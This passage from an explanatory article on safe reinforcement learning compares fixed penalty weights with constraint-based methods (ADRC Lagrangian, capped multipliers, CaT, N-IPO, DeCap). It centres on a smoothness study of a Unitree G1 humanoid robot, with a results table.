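*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the oscillation as a control engineering problem. It replaces the simple update with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the oscillation in simulation, but the method hasn't yet run on real robots.

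Another remedy is to cap the multiplier, but someone has to choose the cap. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it by testing eight fixed multipliers in each environment and keeping the largest that preserves at least 75 per cent of the unconstrained return. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated environments. The algorithm adjusts the weight below the cap, but finding the cap took the same kind of search engineers use to find a fixed weight.

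### A test where fixed weights kept up

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared fixed weights and constraints directly by training a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk smoothly. The fixed-weight version penalised both changes in the robot's actions and changes in their rate of change. The constrained versions included CaT and N-IPO, which is based on Kim and colleagues' barrier. The team's own method, DeCap, builds on CaT but sets much stricter limits for the arms than for the legs. The table gives the average rate at which each policy changed its commands (lower is smoother).

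| Method | Arms | Legs | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed smoothness weights | 1.72 rad/s | 5.92 rad/s | 0.30 m/s |
| CaT | 1.63 rad/s | 6.70 rad/s | 0.29 m/s |
| N-IPO | 1.57 rad/s | 9.06 rad/s | 0.31 m/s |
| DeCap | 0.65 rad/s | 5.02 rad/s | 0.30 m/s |

The fixed weights produced smoother leg motion than CaT and N-IPO, and nearly equal smoothness in the arms. They also kept the robot within the smoothness limits more consistently on most measures, even though the reward didn't include those limits. A simpler reward that penalised only changes in the actions did much worse than any of these methods. The choice of penalty terms therefore mattered more than whether the method used weights or constraints.

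DeCap did better than all of them, especially for the arms. On the real robot, the rate of change in the arms was 0.10, down from 0.25 with the fixed weights, while the legs were almost the same. With DeCap, the robot also walked without help while carrying an unfamiliar 1.2 kg load in one hand, whereas an operator had to step in during the baseline runs.

DeCap has sensitive settings of its own. It begins to penalise a joint at 70 per cent of its limit. When Panchal and colleagues lowered this threshold to 50 per cent, training collapsed. Changing the shape of the penalty reduced violations further but raised the velocity error from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s, so the engineer still had to decide how much accuracy to give up for smoothness.

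The comparison also doesn't show whether DeCap did better because it used constraints or because it treated the arms separately from the legs. CaT applied the legs' loose limits to the whole body, which allowed the arms an acceleration of 600 rad/s², while DeCap limited them to 20 rad/s². The fixed-weight reward also treated arms and legs alike. A weighted sum can include a separate, larger penalty for the arms, but Panchal and colleagues didn't test one.
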